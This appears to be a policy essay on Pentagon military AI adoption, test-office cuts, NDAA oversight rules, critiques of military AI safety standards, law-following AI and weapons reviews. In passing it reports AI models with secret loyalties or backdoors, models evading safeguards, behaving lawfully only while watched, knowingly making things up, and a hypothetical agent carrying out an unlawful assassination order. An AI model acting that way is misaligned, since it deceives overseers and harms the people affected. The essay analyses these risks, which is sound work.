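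The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees realistic testing of major weapons. Congress created it in 1983 after years of failures, including deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle (POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*). In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff to 30. He argued that it performed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons (NavyCRF's *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*). He expected to save $300 million a year.

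The staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* puts the starting figure at 126. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, and GAO says there were several reasons for the drop.

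GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but left staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programs. It warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls" (Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026). Congress had told the office to report within 60 days on how the cuts affected testing, but the office had missed that deadline by May 2026 (Military Times, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). According to an August letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026), the Pentagon had still given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts.

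These cuts matter more for AI built into weapons than for chatbots that help with office work. Even some weapons could miss this check, because middle-tier acquisition, one of the Pentagon's faster routes for buying them, falls outside the office's formal mandate. The number of models to check has also grown. In May 2026 the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of frontier AI on its most highly classified networks to eight, and Kane and Chaudhry say it did not expand its evaluation capacity to match.

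### What Congress requires

The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive duties that Congress has written into law. Congress added several in the 2026 defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025, three weeks before Hegseth issued his strategy.

Section 1533 requires a team led by the head of the AI office to oversee assessment of AI models across the department. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives the deadlines as June 2026 for the team and June 2027 for a common assessment framework. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and "compliance with ethical principles", as quoted by Lawfare. The department must assess its major AI systems by 2028, and the team ends by 2030, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025).

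This is the most direct legal counterweight to the strategy, but the framework is not due until June 2027, while the 30-day rule is already in force. The Pentagon could adopt several generations of models before it has a common standard for judging them.

Section 1535 deals with more distant risks. It required a steering committee on the future of AI by 1 April 2026, with quarterly meetings to study where the technology is heading, its dangers and what adversaries are doing (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025)). The committee must also consider how to defend against an adversary's advanced AI (Harper, 2025). Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027. The committee can recommend policy, but its study does not stop anyone from fielding a model.

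Section 6603, which is in force, directs the intelligence agencies to set testing standards for common uses of AI, based on the risk of each use. This is closer to the comparison above than the strategy is, since a tool that summarises news articles would need less testing than one that helps to choose targets.

Congress also wants to field AI quickly. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act contains both a program for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the act, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

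A separate Senate bill would make AI companies tell the Pentagon more about the models it already uses. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed it in October 2026. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. These companies would have to disclose cases in which a model had evaded its safeguards or acted without being prompted, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model.

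The bill is compatible with fielding AI first, because it calls for warnings about models in use and does not require a test before deployment. But it relies on companies to notice misbehaviour and report it honestly, which is a weakness. The bill remains a proposal, though Banks has also described similar reporting rules as part of the annual defence act (Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*), which might be a quicker route into law.

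### Whether units learn by using AI

Hegseth's case depends on units learning from using AI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, doubts that they will learn much without realistic tests. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* argues that adoption without credible benchmarks risks becoming a "faith-based enterprise". The number of benchmarking studies on language models rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2% concerned defence, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biosecurity. Standard benchmarks use fixed questions with clear answers, whereas a military staff works with incomplete information and an enemy trying to mislead it.

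CSIS proposes "uplift" studies, which compare how well people do the same task with and without AI:

uplift = performance with AI − performance without AI.

To test whether a model improves planning, two similar staffs could plan the same operation in a wargame, one with the model and one without. Judges who do not know which staff used the model could then count the errors in each plan. Usage figures cannot replace this comparison, since soldiers may use a tool because their commander told them to, or because it saves effort even though it makes their work worse.

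User feedback has a similar gap, because analysts cannot rate early warnings that an agent discards. Three million users will find a one-in-a-million fault only if they can see it when it happens. To find the missing warnings, someone would have to read a sample of the reports the agent rejected.

Supporters of the strategy can answer that even a realistic test relies on a guess about the next war, and that the model may be out of date by the time the results arrive. Hegseth's alternative is "continuous field experimentation", with feedback "within days not years" and updates faster than the enemy can adapt. He also ordered better simulations, criteria for sound experiments and measures of mission impact, so his strategy contains some of what CSIS wants. An uplift study need not delay fielding much either. If the Pentagon gave a new model to a randomly chosen half of its units a month before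 the rest, it could measure the difference while fielding the model.

In December 2025, GAO recommended a similar compromise for weapons in general, with testers involved from the start, repeated testing and continual input from users. The Pentagon accepted seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

Even with faster feedback, months of smooth office work in peacetime may reveal little about how a model will cope in war. An enemy who discovers how to fool the model has good reason to wait for a war before using the trick. Units would therefore need opponents who attack the model during exercises, one form of the realistic testing that CSIS recommends.

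Kane and Chaudhry add that hurried evaluation could slow adoption. People tend to defer to confident, precise advice from a machine, but operators who do not know how a model fails may also learn to distrust it and work around it. The demonstrations due in July 2026 would have provided some early evidence of whether Hegseth's approach produces AI that units can use. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed the deadline and has not said how the projects are going.

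## The case that military demand distorts safety research

The adoption argument and the case for fielding AI early both assume that armed forces should use more AI. Other critics object to military demand itself. Some safety engineers say this demand lowers the standards for dangerous equipment. Scholars of law and coups warn that an obedient AI would also obey criminal orders. Some people in the alignment community fear that military money will feed an arms race and turn safety researchers into military suppliers.

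Defenders of military funding usually answer that militaries will build AI regardless, that the money pays for basic research, and that researchers who abstain leave the deployed systems worse aligned. These answers address the worry about money much more than the worries about safety standards or criminal orders.

### Whether talk of alignment lowers the bar

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism". Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. They argue that developers have replaced the methods engineers use for reactors and weapons with vaguer ones, while keeping some of the old names, and have used a supposed arms race with China as an excuse. A military buyer may then believe that a model has met an engineering standard when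 nobody has tested it against that standard.

The older method starts with a risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody must act. Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found risk analysis, proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, roughly the risk people accept in daily life.

The Pentagon's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882, applies the same idea to military equipment. It classes any accident that could kill someone as catastrophic, then grades the risk by how likely the accident is during the equipment's life. A chance above 1 in 1,000 is a high risk, which only a senior acquisition official may accept. A chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million is a serious risk, and anything lower is a medium risk, which the program's own manager may accept.

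Once a threshold exists, engineers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system meets the threshold in a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West say that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gets this backwards, because it uses the safety case to help set the threshold. Other developers promise to show that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", but do not define a catastrophe or say how unlikely it must be.

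"Red-teaming" has changed its meaning too. In cybersecurity, it means staging an attack to test whether an organisation can detect intruders and respond. AI developers use it to mean prompting a model until it produces something harmful and then adjusting its safeguards.

Khlaaf and Myers West dislike the word "alignment" because it concerns the objective a system pursues, whereas safety concerns the harm the system causes. A targeting system can pursue the right objective and still kill the wrong people. They cite reports that Israeli forces in Gaza relied on models that transcribed and translated intercepted Arabic badly. The forces also estimated how many civilians were near a target from mobile phone signals, which missed switched-off phones and children without phones. Such errors compound when one system's output feeds the next. If three steps are each right 95% of the time, and their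 errors are independent, all three are right only 86% of the time.

They think foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots) miss conventional thresholds largely because each threshold is set for a particular use. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general. A model that might draft memos or select targets has no single list of hazards, and a high score on a general benchmark does not provide one. Commercial models also give an enemy more ways to attack, for example by tampering with the public web pages that developers use as training data.

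The paper cites safety integrity levels, which engineers use for equipment such as emergency shutdown systems. Equipment at the lowest level may fail up to one time in ten when needed, and equipment at the highest at most one time in 10,000. To be 95% confident that equipment meets the lowest level, a tester would need about 30 trials without a failure, compared with about 30,000 for the highest. The paper does not grade any model this way, but the best model in the HalluLens test invented answers more than one time in ten, and a safety function with that failure rate would not reach even the lowest level.

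In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to four frontier AI companies. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the time allowed, and thought that, on the published evidence, the models would probably not meet the usual thresholds for critical military work. Khlaaf also pointed to xAI, one of the four companies, whose model Grok had just praised Hitler after the company changed its standing instructions. This suggested that a company or an enemy could push a military model towards its preferred views.

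Khlaaf accepted that some experimental contracts do not need full testing, but argued that these did because the Pentagon had announced that they would help with "critical national security challenges". The tests could have been done after the contracts were signed and before the models were deployed, but within a year Central Command was using Claude, made by another of the four companies, to rank targets in Iran.

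The claim that militaries will build AI regardless does not answer this objection, because it leaves open how safe the AI should be. Khlaaf and Myers West would recognise it as the arms-race reasoning they criticise.

MIL-STD-882 supports a better reply. The standard does not rely on failure rates for software, because they are so hard to estimate. It calls for more thorough checks as the software gains more control over a hazard, and for the most critical software, engineers must analyse the code. Code analysis does not work for neural networks, but interpretability research might eventually provide a substitute. A hazard analysis for an intelligence tool ought to include the risk that the model knowingly makes things up, as GPT-5 did, although Khlaaf and Myers West call worries about a model's intentions speculative.

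Alignment research can therefore help a system meet a threshold, but only if somebody sets one and refuses systems that miss it. An impatient buyer can easily field a system that pursues hidden objectives, especially if nobody has looked for them. Yet when AE Studio announced AICRAFT, its DARPA-funded project, it assumed that the military would refuse such systems because nobody could field them. The Pentagon's record supports the critics. Its Task Force Lima was responsible for working out how to evaluate foundation models. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, it chose general capability tests over the established safety methods, and its successor concentrates on rapid experimentation.

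They want the public to decide, through its representatives, how much risk is tolerable. Starr held that technologists should measure risks and leave that decision to society. Military practice is less democratic, since a program manager can accept a medium risk of killing someone without consulting voters. But unlike a company's safety team, the manager ultimately answers to elected officials.

They also reject average human performance as the threshold, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. An uplift study of the kind CSIS proposes could show that planners make fewer mistakes with a model than without it, but not whether the remaining mistakes are few enough or whether the model has added a new and worse kind.

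### Orders that a system should refuse

Suppose that alignment research succeeds and a military AI reliably does what its commander intends. The danger then lies in what the commander intends.

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems openly loyal to one person. Someone inside an AI company could give a system a secret loyalty that the military's security tests would miss and that would take effect after deployment. A small group could also keep the most capable systems for its own use and gain an overwhelming advantage in hacking, weapons design or strategy.

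Legal scholars raise a similar worry, drawing on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. A human agent has no duty to obey an unlawful instruction. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) points out that nothing guarantees the same of an AI agent. It uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that breaks the law whenever doing so serves its master. Such an agent might obey the law most of the time to keep its master out of trouble, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit.

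In one scenario, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election orders a team of military hacking agents to kill the other candidate. The agents take control of the candidate's self-driving campaign bus, steer it off a bridge and make the attack look like the work of foreign hackers. The system does not malfunction. It would pass a test of steerability, and it is also controllable, because the president could stop it at any moment.

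Human subordinates might refuse unlawful orders. American soldiers have a duty to disobey some of them, even from the president. Officials who break the law can also go to prison, but an AI agent has no fear of that. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a personal blog post, OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak ranks harm to democracy among the most important risks of AI and thinks it gets too little attention.

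O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents should be loyal only within the law. Anyone wanting to use an agent in a high-stakes government role would first have to show that it follows the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, stress that an agent must follow the law even when told to break it. The agent would not need to obey every minor regulation. Core criminal and constitutional law matter most, and the agent could sometimes take a legal risk or consult a human lawyer.

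Advocates of law-following AI prefer the law to a developer's ethical views because an elected legislature has a better claim to decide such things than a company's employees. They cite the dispute over Google's Gemini, which drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse after Google tried to make its pictures more varied. Defense Secretary Hegseth has the same complaint about models with ideological tuning. A law-following model is also compatible, in principle, with the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use", since it would refuse only what the contract does not cover. But the contract term does not require the model to refuse anything.

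Commanders would worry about wrongful refusals, because when unlawful orders are rare, most of the orders that even a fairly accurate model refuses will be lawful. Suppose, with invented figures, that one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and that a model recognises 99% of the unlawful orders but also wrongly refuses 1% of the lawful ones. Out of a million orders, it would rightly refuse 99 and wrongly refuse about 10,000. Officers would soon learn to override it. The model could send doubtful orders to a lawyer instead, but 10,000 referrals take time, and a unit under fire may not be able to wait.

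This objection leaves the case for alignment research largely intact. O'Keefe and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to make an agent reliably obey any set of constraints, including legal ones, so a commander who sincerely wants a law-abiding agent may not get one. They also present law-following AI as a way for the military and intelligence agencies to adopt agents safely, since a flat ban would give up real benefits and foreign rivals might not follow it.

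Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds the proposal legally workable but doubts its technical side, because an agent could behave lawfully during evaluation and stop when oversight weakens. This is the same problem of evaluation awareness, applied to obeying the law instead of the developer's instructions. Law-following AI is still an early idea, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call it only "plausibly desirable".

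The objection does challenge the idea that military demand will produce the right research. That demand probably will produce the right research on secret loyalties. The Pentagon doesn't want military AI that secretly answers to a software executive or to Beijing, so it has strong reason to fund ways of finding backdoors, the hidden behaviours of sleeper agents. It has less reason to fund a model that would refuse a general's orders. The White House memorandum favours the operator, and EdgeRunner's researchers want models that never refuse.

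Defenders of military funding have little to say about this gap. Calling the work basic research does not close it, because a better method of steering AI is as useful to a coup plotter as to a lawful commander. Their warning about worse-aligned systems could even weaken their case, since a coup might fail if the AI disobeyed the plotter. But a country would be foolish to rely on malfunctions to prevent a coup, especially since the same faults would appear in lawful operations.

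The two dangers may also occur together. In the forum discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one participant argued that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it heavily, and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. A misaligned system could then easily take power for itself. If that is right, defences against coups also protect against loss of human control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend several that do not depend on perfect alignment, such as wider access to the most advanced systems and buying critical AI from more than one supplier.

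### Taking the military's money

In early 2026 AE Studio advertised AICRAFT on LessWrong, a web forum popular with alignment researchers. The science journalist Mordechai Rorvig, who is strongly anti-war, replied that such offers did not belong on an AI safety forum, and compared the post to a petrochemical company recruiting at an environmental conference for greener oil extraction. Rorvig argued that militaries want AI that is dangerous by design, so aligning AI with a military cannot be the goal of AI safety. In another discussion Rorvig called narrow alignment "necessary but not sufficient" for safety, and wanted AI to have firm moral principles as well.

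One defender of the project answered that AICRAFT falls under category 6.1, the Pentagon's budget label for basic research, and so resembles a grant from the National Science Foundation. Objecting to it, on this view, would mean objecting to all basic alignment research. This is a fair reply to the charge that the researchers would be building weapons, but it leaves open who chooses the problems and what happens to the results. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a LessWrong post about a larger DARPA program, openly welcomes it as a step towards getting alignment research into "government and military applications", which the program's supporters see as its purpose.

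A blunter reply was that if alignment researchers refused the department's money, the department would still build AI, but with fewer and less capable people working on alignment. On this view, refusing would let researchers avoid complicity but make the outcome worse. A further claim in the same reply was that the department has a stronger incentive than the AI companies to solve alignment, because it cannot deploy systems that pursue hidden objectives.

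These two claims are in tension. If the department cannot deploy misaligned systems, researchers who decline to work with it delay its use of AI, which is what an opponent of military AI wants. If it will deploy them anyway, it needs alignment less than the adoption argument implies. Both claims can be partly true. The department may use poorly understood models for paperwork and target lists while it hesitates to let them run operations alone. In that case, alignment research would make the present uses safer and make more dangerous ones possible.

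A simple formula shows why this matters:

expected failures = number of uses × chance of failure per use.

If research halves the chance of failure, and the military responds by using AI three times as much, failures rise by half. Some of those extra uses would replace people who also make mistakes, so more AI failures need not mean more harm. But supporters of the adoption argument expect wider use, and they have not shown that safety would improve faster than use would grow. The reply that abstaining makes deployed systems worse addresses only the chance of failure per use and ignores the number of uses.

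More reliable military AI could also feed an arms race, because an army gains more from AI it can trust, which gives its rivals more reason to hurry. Some forum users hope to use this rivalry by persuading governments to race each other to solve alignment. That might work if leaders believed a misaligned AI would hurt its owner first. Others doubt that a military would ever choose a more controllable system over a more lethal one.

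An earlier case gives some support to the worry that researchers will become suppliers. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Important news for AI alignment*, promoted a program of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA. A reader objected that the program looked like research on making AI more capable and asked what it had to do with alignment. One comment proves little about the program, but the word "alignment" is vague enough for funders to apply it to many kinds of research, and researchers who need the money may not object.

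A commenter on the AICRAFT post asked AE Studio whether the funders wanted more reliable versions of today's language models or a way to align systems far more capable than people. AE Studio replied that it was evaluating the proposals itself and wanted ideas with high potential for alignment that would otherwise go untested. It declined to be more specific because it didn't want to limit the range of proposals. Researchers are therefore free to propose work on catastrophic risk, but the reply doesn't show which kind of work the Pentagon would pay to continue.

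Military work might also affect the models themselves. One forum commenter feared that training a model to help kill people could make it more willing to harm people in general. This is still a guess, but researchers could test it.

An older LessWrong debate was about whether it would be good for parts of the US military to take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. The person who raised the question thought that military budgets could increase spending on AI safety research tenfold, and that officers who understood the risk might be more careful with their own AI projects. The possible downsides were that a clumsy approach could turn officials against the subject for years, and that a large government project might be expensive and useless.

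One participant in that debate feared AI aligned with a government as much as unaligned AI, and thought AI aligned with the US Army would be "really bad". Another answered that even an enemy's values have more in common with ours than a misaligned AI's would. That answer will tend to persuade people who expect misalignment to destroy humanity, and they will tend to accept military funding as a result. It is much less persuasive to people who mainly fear what a government would do with an AI that obeys it.

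## What the law of war and weapons reviews require

An impatient military may field AI that nobody understands well, as the Pentagon's critics fear. The law of war could prevent this, because commanders must obey it even when predictable AI is slow or expensive to get. If the law requires weapons to be predictable, militaries need at least part of what alignment research offers, whatever their leaders think of that research.

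### Three rules that depend on foresight

A commander might send a drone to circle over a hundred square kilometres and destroy any air-defence radar it finds, with no radio link after launch. Israel's Harpy drone could already find and attack radars by itself in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

The main rules for such an attack are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that more than 170 states have joined. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the substance of these rules.

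Distinction means that forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. The protocol also bans weapons whose effects "cannot be limited" as the law requires. The commander needs to know before launch whether the drone might home in on the weather radar at a civilian airport, because no human will choose the target afterwards.

Proportionality forbids an attack that "may be expected to cause" civilian harm that is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage, so the commander has to forecast both. If a drone sent to destroy a radar has a 10% chance of hitting a house and killing the 20 people inside, the expected number of deaths is two. The law does not prescribe this arithmetic, but a commander who cannot tell whether the chance is 1% or 50% can hardly judge whether the expected harm is excessive.

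Precautions in attack include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing the weapon likely to harm the fewest civilians, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. To choose between the drone and a guided missile, the commander must compare their likely effects. Calling off the attack requires controllability, which this drone lacks once launched, so the commander would have to compensate beforehand, perhaps by restricting it to a smaller area and a shorter time.

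None of these rules requires great accuracy, but a weapon is easier to use lawfully when its error is known. An old howitzer scatters its shells widely, but its crew knows roughly how widely, so a commander can use it in open desert and hold fire near a town.

### Consistent performance and foreseeable results

In *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Arthur Holland Michel distinguishes technical from operational predictability. Technical predictability is whether a system performs as consistently as it did in testing, and operational predictability is how well people can anticipate what it will do in the field.

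If a drone that attacks radars recognises 98% of them in test after test, it is technically predictable. Its commander still cannot say which radar it will hit, when, or who will be standing nearby, because all of that depends on what the drone encounters. Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable, since forces want autonomous systems partly for situations that nobody can plan for in advance.

Following the three rules mainly requires operational predictability, and a military can get more of it without improving the software. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint study by the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), recommends limiting an attack's targets, area and duration, controlling the surroundings, and having humans supervise the weapon. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles is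 fairly easy to use lawfully because its task is narrow and there are usually few civilians nearby.

The law gives militaries a reason to want foreseeable results, but they can often get those results by restricting a weapon instead of paying for research. This weakens the adoption argument somewhat. However, restrictions make the weapon less useful, and the drone becomes harder to restrict safely if its targets move into a city.

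### How a weapons review works

Article 36 of the protocol obliges each party to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". Procedures differ, but a review along the lines of the Red Cross's 2006 guide would go roughly like this:

1. Officials decide whether the item is a weapon, or a means or method of warfare. If it is none of these, the review ends.
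2. Reviewers establish how forces would normally use it. They do not have to foresee every possible misuse.
3. They look for a specific ban, such as those on chemical weapons and blinding lasers. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, so the drone passes.
4. They apply the general rules. A weapon must not be of a nature to cause needless suffering or be inherently indiscriminate. Reviewers look at its accuracy, its failure rate and whether users can limit its effects in space and time.
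5. They approve the weapon, reject it or attach conditions, such as a ban on using the drone near airports. A significant modification should lead to a new review.

Predictability matters most at the fourth step, where the standard is fairly low. A weapon is inherently indiscriminate only if, in normal use, forces cannot direct it at a military target or cannot limit its effects. The drone would probably pass if it worked well in a desert, and its commander would then have to judge each attack.

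The United States is not bound by Article 36, but its own policy has required legal reviews of weapons since 1974. Pentagon lawyers ask much the same questions as in steps 3 and 4. Autonomous weapons must also satisfy Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the original directive listed human error, coding mistakes and enemy cyberattacks among the possible causes of failure.

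The current version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) treats a weapon as autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from its operator. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. They look for evidence that it works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it keeps to the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it should break off the engagement or request input from its operator.

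The directive comes closer to requiring alignment than the treaty does, because it measures the weapon against its commander's intent. The Department of Defense also requires a new senior review if the algorithms, missions, environments or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, generally do not need the senior review. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent after a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may find and attack them individually, or whether doing so would make it autonomous.

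### Whether the Pentagon revised the directive in 2026

President Trump's security memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to revise the directive and required a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public one.

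The annual review is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons stay under the chain of command, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Some Democrats feared that the revision would weaken safety checks. Michael Horowitz, the former official responsible for updating the directive in 2022, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

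Congress may write the directive's review process into law instead of relying on that trust. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would do so. Weapons would need controls that let operators intervene or stop them, and records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that they work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

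A statute would make a practical difference because the directive is only departmental policy. In theory, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could waive the senior review, though not the law of war that the review helps to enforce. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to put strong safeguards into the act.

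### What 30,000 clean trials would prove

Neither Article 36 nor the directive sets a maximum failure rate. Suppose reviewers nevertheless wanted to show that the drone attacks the wrong object less than once in 10,000 missions. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

After a clean run, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The limit is where

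(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Demonstrating a limit of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the drone fails once, the number rises to about 47,000. Nobody will fly that many live missions to test one weapon, so most of the trials would have to be simulations, and the result would be only as reliable as the simulator.

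The figure also holds only if the trials resemble the missions. Suppose only 300 of the 30,000 trials took place in heavy smoke. The upper limit on the failure rate in smoke is then 3/300, or 1%. If half of the missions in the next war take place in smoke, the overall failure rate could still be 0.5%, fifty times the rate that testers thought they had ruled out.

An enemy makes this worse by choosing the conditions. Suppose the drone always mistakes a bus for a radar when the bus has a certain pattern of metal strips on its roof, and that such a pattern turns up by chance once in a million trials. A test of 30,000 trials would miss the flaw about 97% of the time. An enemy who discovered the flaw could trigger it at will, and the average failure rate would then be of little use to the commander.

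Replacing the model also undermines the test record, because trials of the old model count towards the new one only if the two behave alike, which is uncertain. The Pentagon's rule is that new models should be deployable within 30 days of release, so testers starting over would need about 1,000 trials a day without a failure to reach 30,000 in time. With 1,000 failure-free trials in the whole month, they could rule out only failure rates above 0.3%.

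Monthly replacement would also make the directive harder to apply. If the Pentagon treated each new model in a weapon as a substantial change, senior officials would have to review the weapon up to twelve times a year. If it did not, their approval would cover software they had never considered. Hegseth's 30-day rule is about AI models in general, and it is unclear how often it would lead to changes inside weapons.

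Engineers can approve a new howitzer after firing a few hundred shells rather than 30,000, because they can use physics to predict how the results carry over to other ranges and weather. There is no comparable theory for neural networks. Interpretability research might eventually supply part of one by showing what a model responds to, and therefore where it is likely to fail. This is a better legal argument for funding the research than any required failure rate, because it concerns whether a commander can foresee results outside the test. Such evidence would be even more valuable if a model behaved differently when it recognised a test.

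### Whether the law regulates machines or people

Many military lawyers would say that this asks too much of the law. They hold that the law requires people to use reasonable judgement and does not set a level of predictability for machines. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* says that the rules bind persons, and that a weapon need not make legal decisions. The Pentagon's 2023 update to the directive likewise kept the duty of "appropriate care" on commanders and operators (Garamone 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

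Courts have judged commanders by what they reasonably believed. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic devastated northern Norway because he expected a Soviet pursuit, which never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948 because the danger had seemed real to him. A commander whose drone unexpectedly hit a bus could offer a similar defence if the drone's tests had been good.

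The American standard is also deliberately flexible. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the directive leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" vague because the right level depends on the situation. Commanders have always deployed soldiers whose actions they could not fully predict, and the law has never prohibited this.

A drone, unlike a soldier, has no legal duties of its own, so more depends on what its commander knew at launch. A commander who has no idea what a weapon will do cannot reasonably expect an attack to be proportionate, so the law requires some predictability. It leaves open how much evidence is enough, and a commander in a hurry will probably accept less than a cautious one would.

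Most parties to Additional Protocol I are not known to review weapons regularly. States that do seldom publish the results, and Article 36 does not require them to. There seems to be no public record of a state rejecting a weapon because its AI was too unpredictable. States may have rejected such weapons in secret, but developers cannot learn from secret rejections what standard to meet, and research agencies can hardly cite them to justify a budget.

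### The UN talks

A treaty could set a clearer standard. In 2021 the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and in 2023 the United Nations set a 2026 target for a binding ban on fully autonomous ones.

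The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to discuss what could become the basis of an agreement, as Travers (2026) explained beforehand in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*. Russia blocked formal treaty negotiations, and the 128 countries will instead keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that American opposition also helped to weaken the outcome, which leaves open whether any future measures would be binding.

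The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Most governments want to go further, and in December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more talks. A willing group could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions, but the countries building the most advanced weapons would probably stay out. For now, militaries have only the older, more general rules for judging how predictable an autonomous weapon must be.

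### What the law leaves out

Much military AI never reaches a weapons review because it is not a weapon. When Central Command used Claude to help produce and rank targets in Iran, people still decided on the strikes and other systems carried them out. At 1,000 targets in 24 hours, a single team checking them in turn would have had 86 seconds for each. There were presumably many teams, but at that pace a human decision might still add little.

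Early in that war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their data labelled as a military facility. The data were reportedly out of date, and NOTUS does not say that AI caused the mistake. Still, the case shows the limits of a weapons review, which would pass a munition that hits exactly where its crew aims it. The people involved had a duty to verify the target, but no treaty required anyone to review the database or any software that drew on it.

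CSIS wants the directive to cover software as well as drones and missiles. Under CSIS's definition, a program that picked targets and sent drones to attack them without human intervention would itself count as an autonomous weapon. Software that only recommends targets would still fall outside the definition whenever a person approves the strike.

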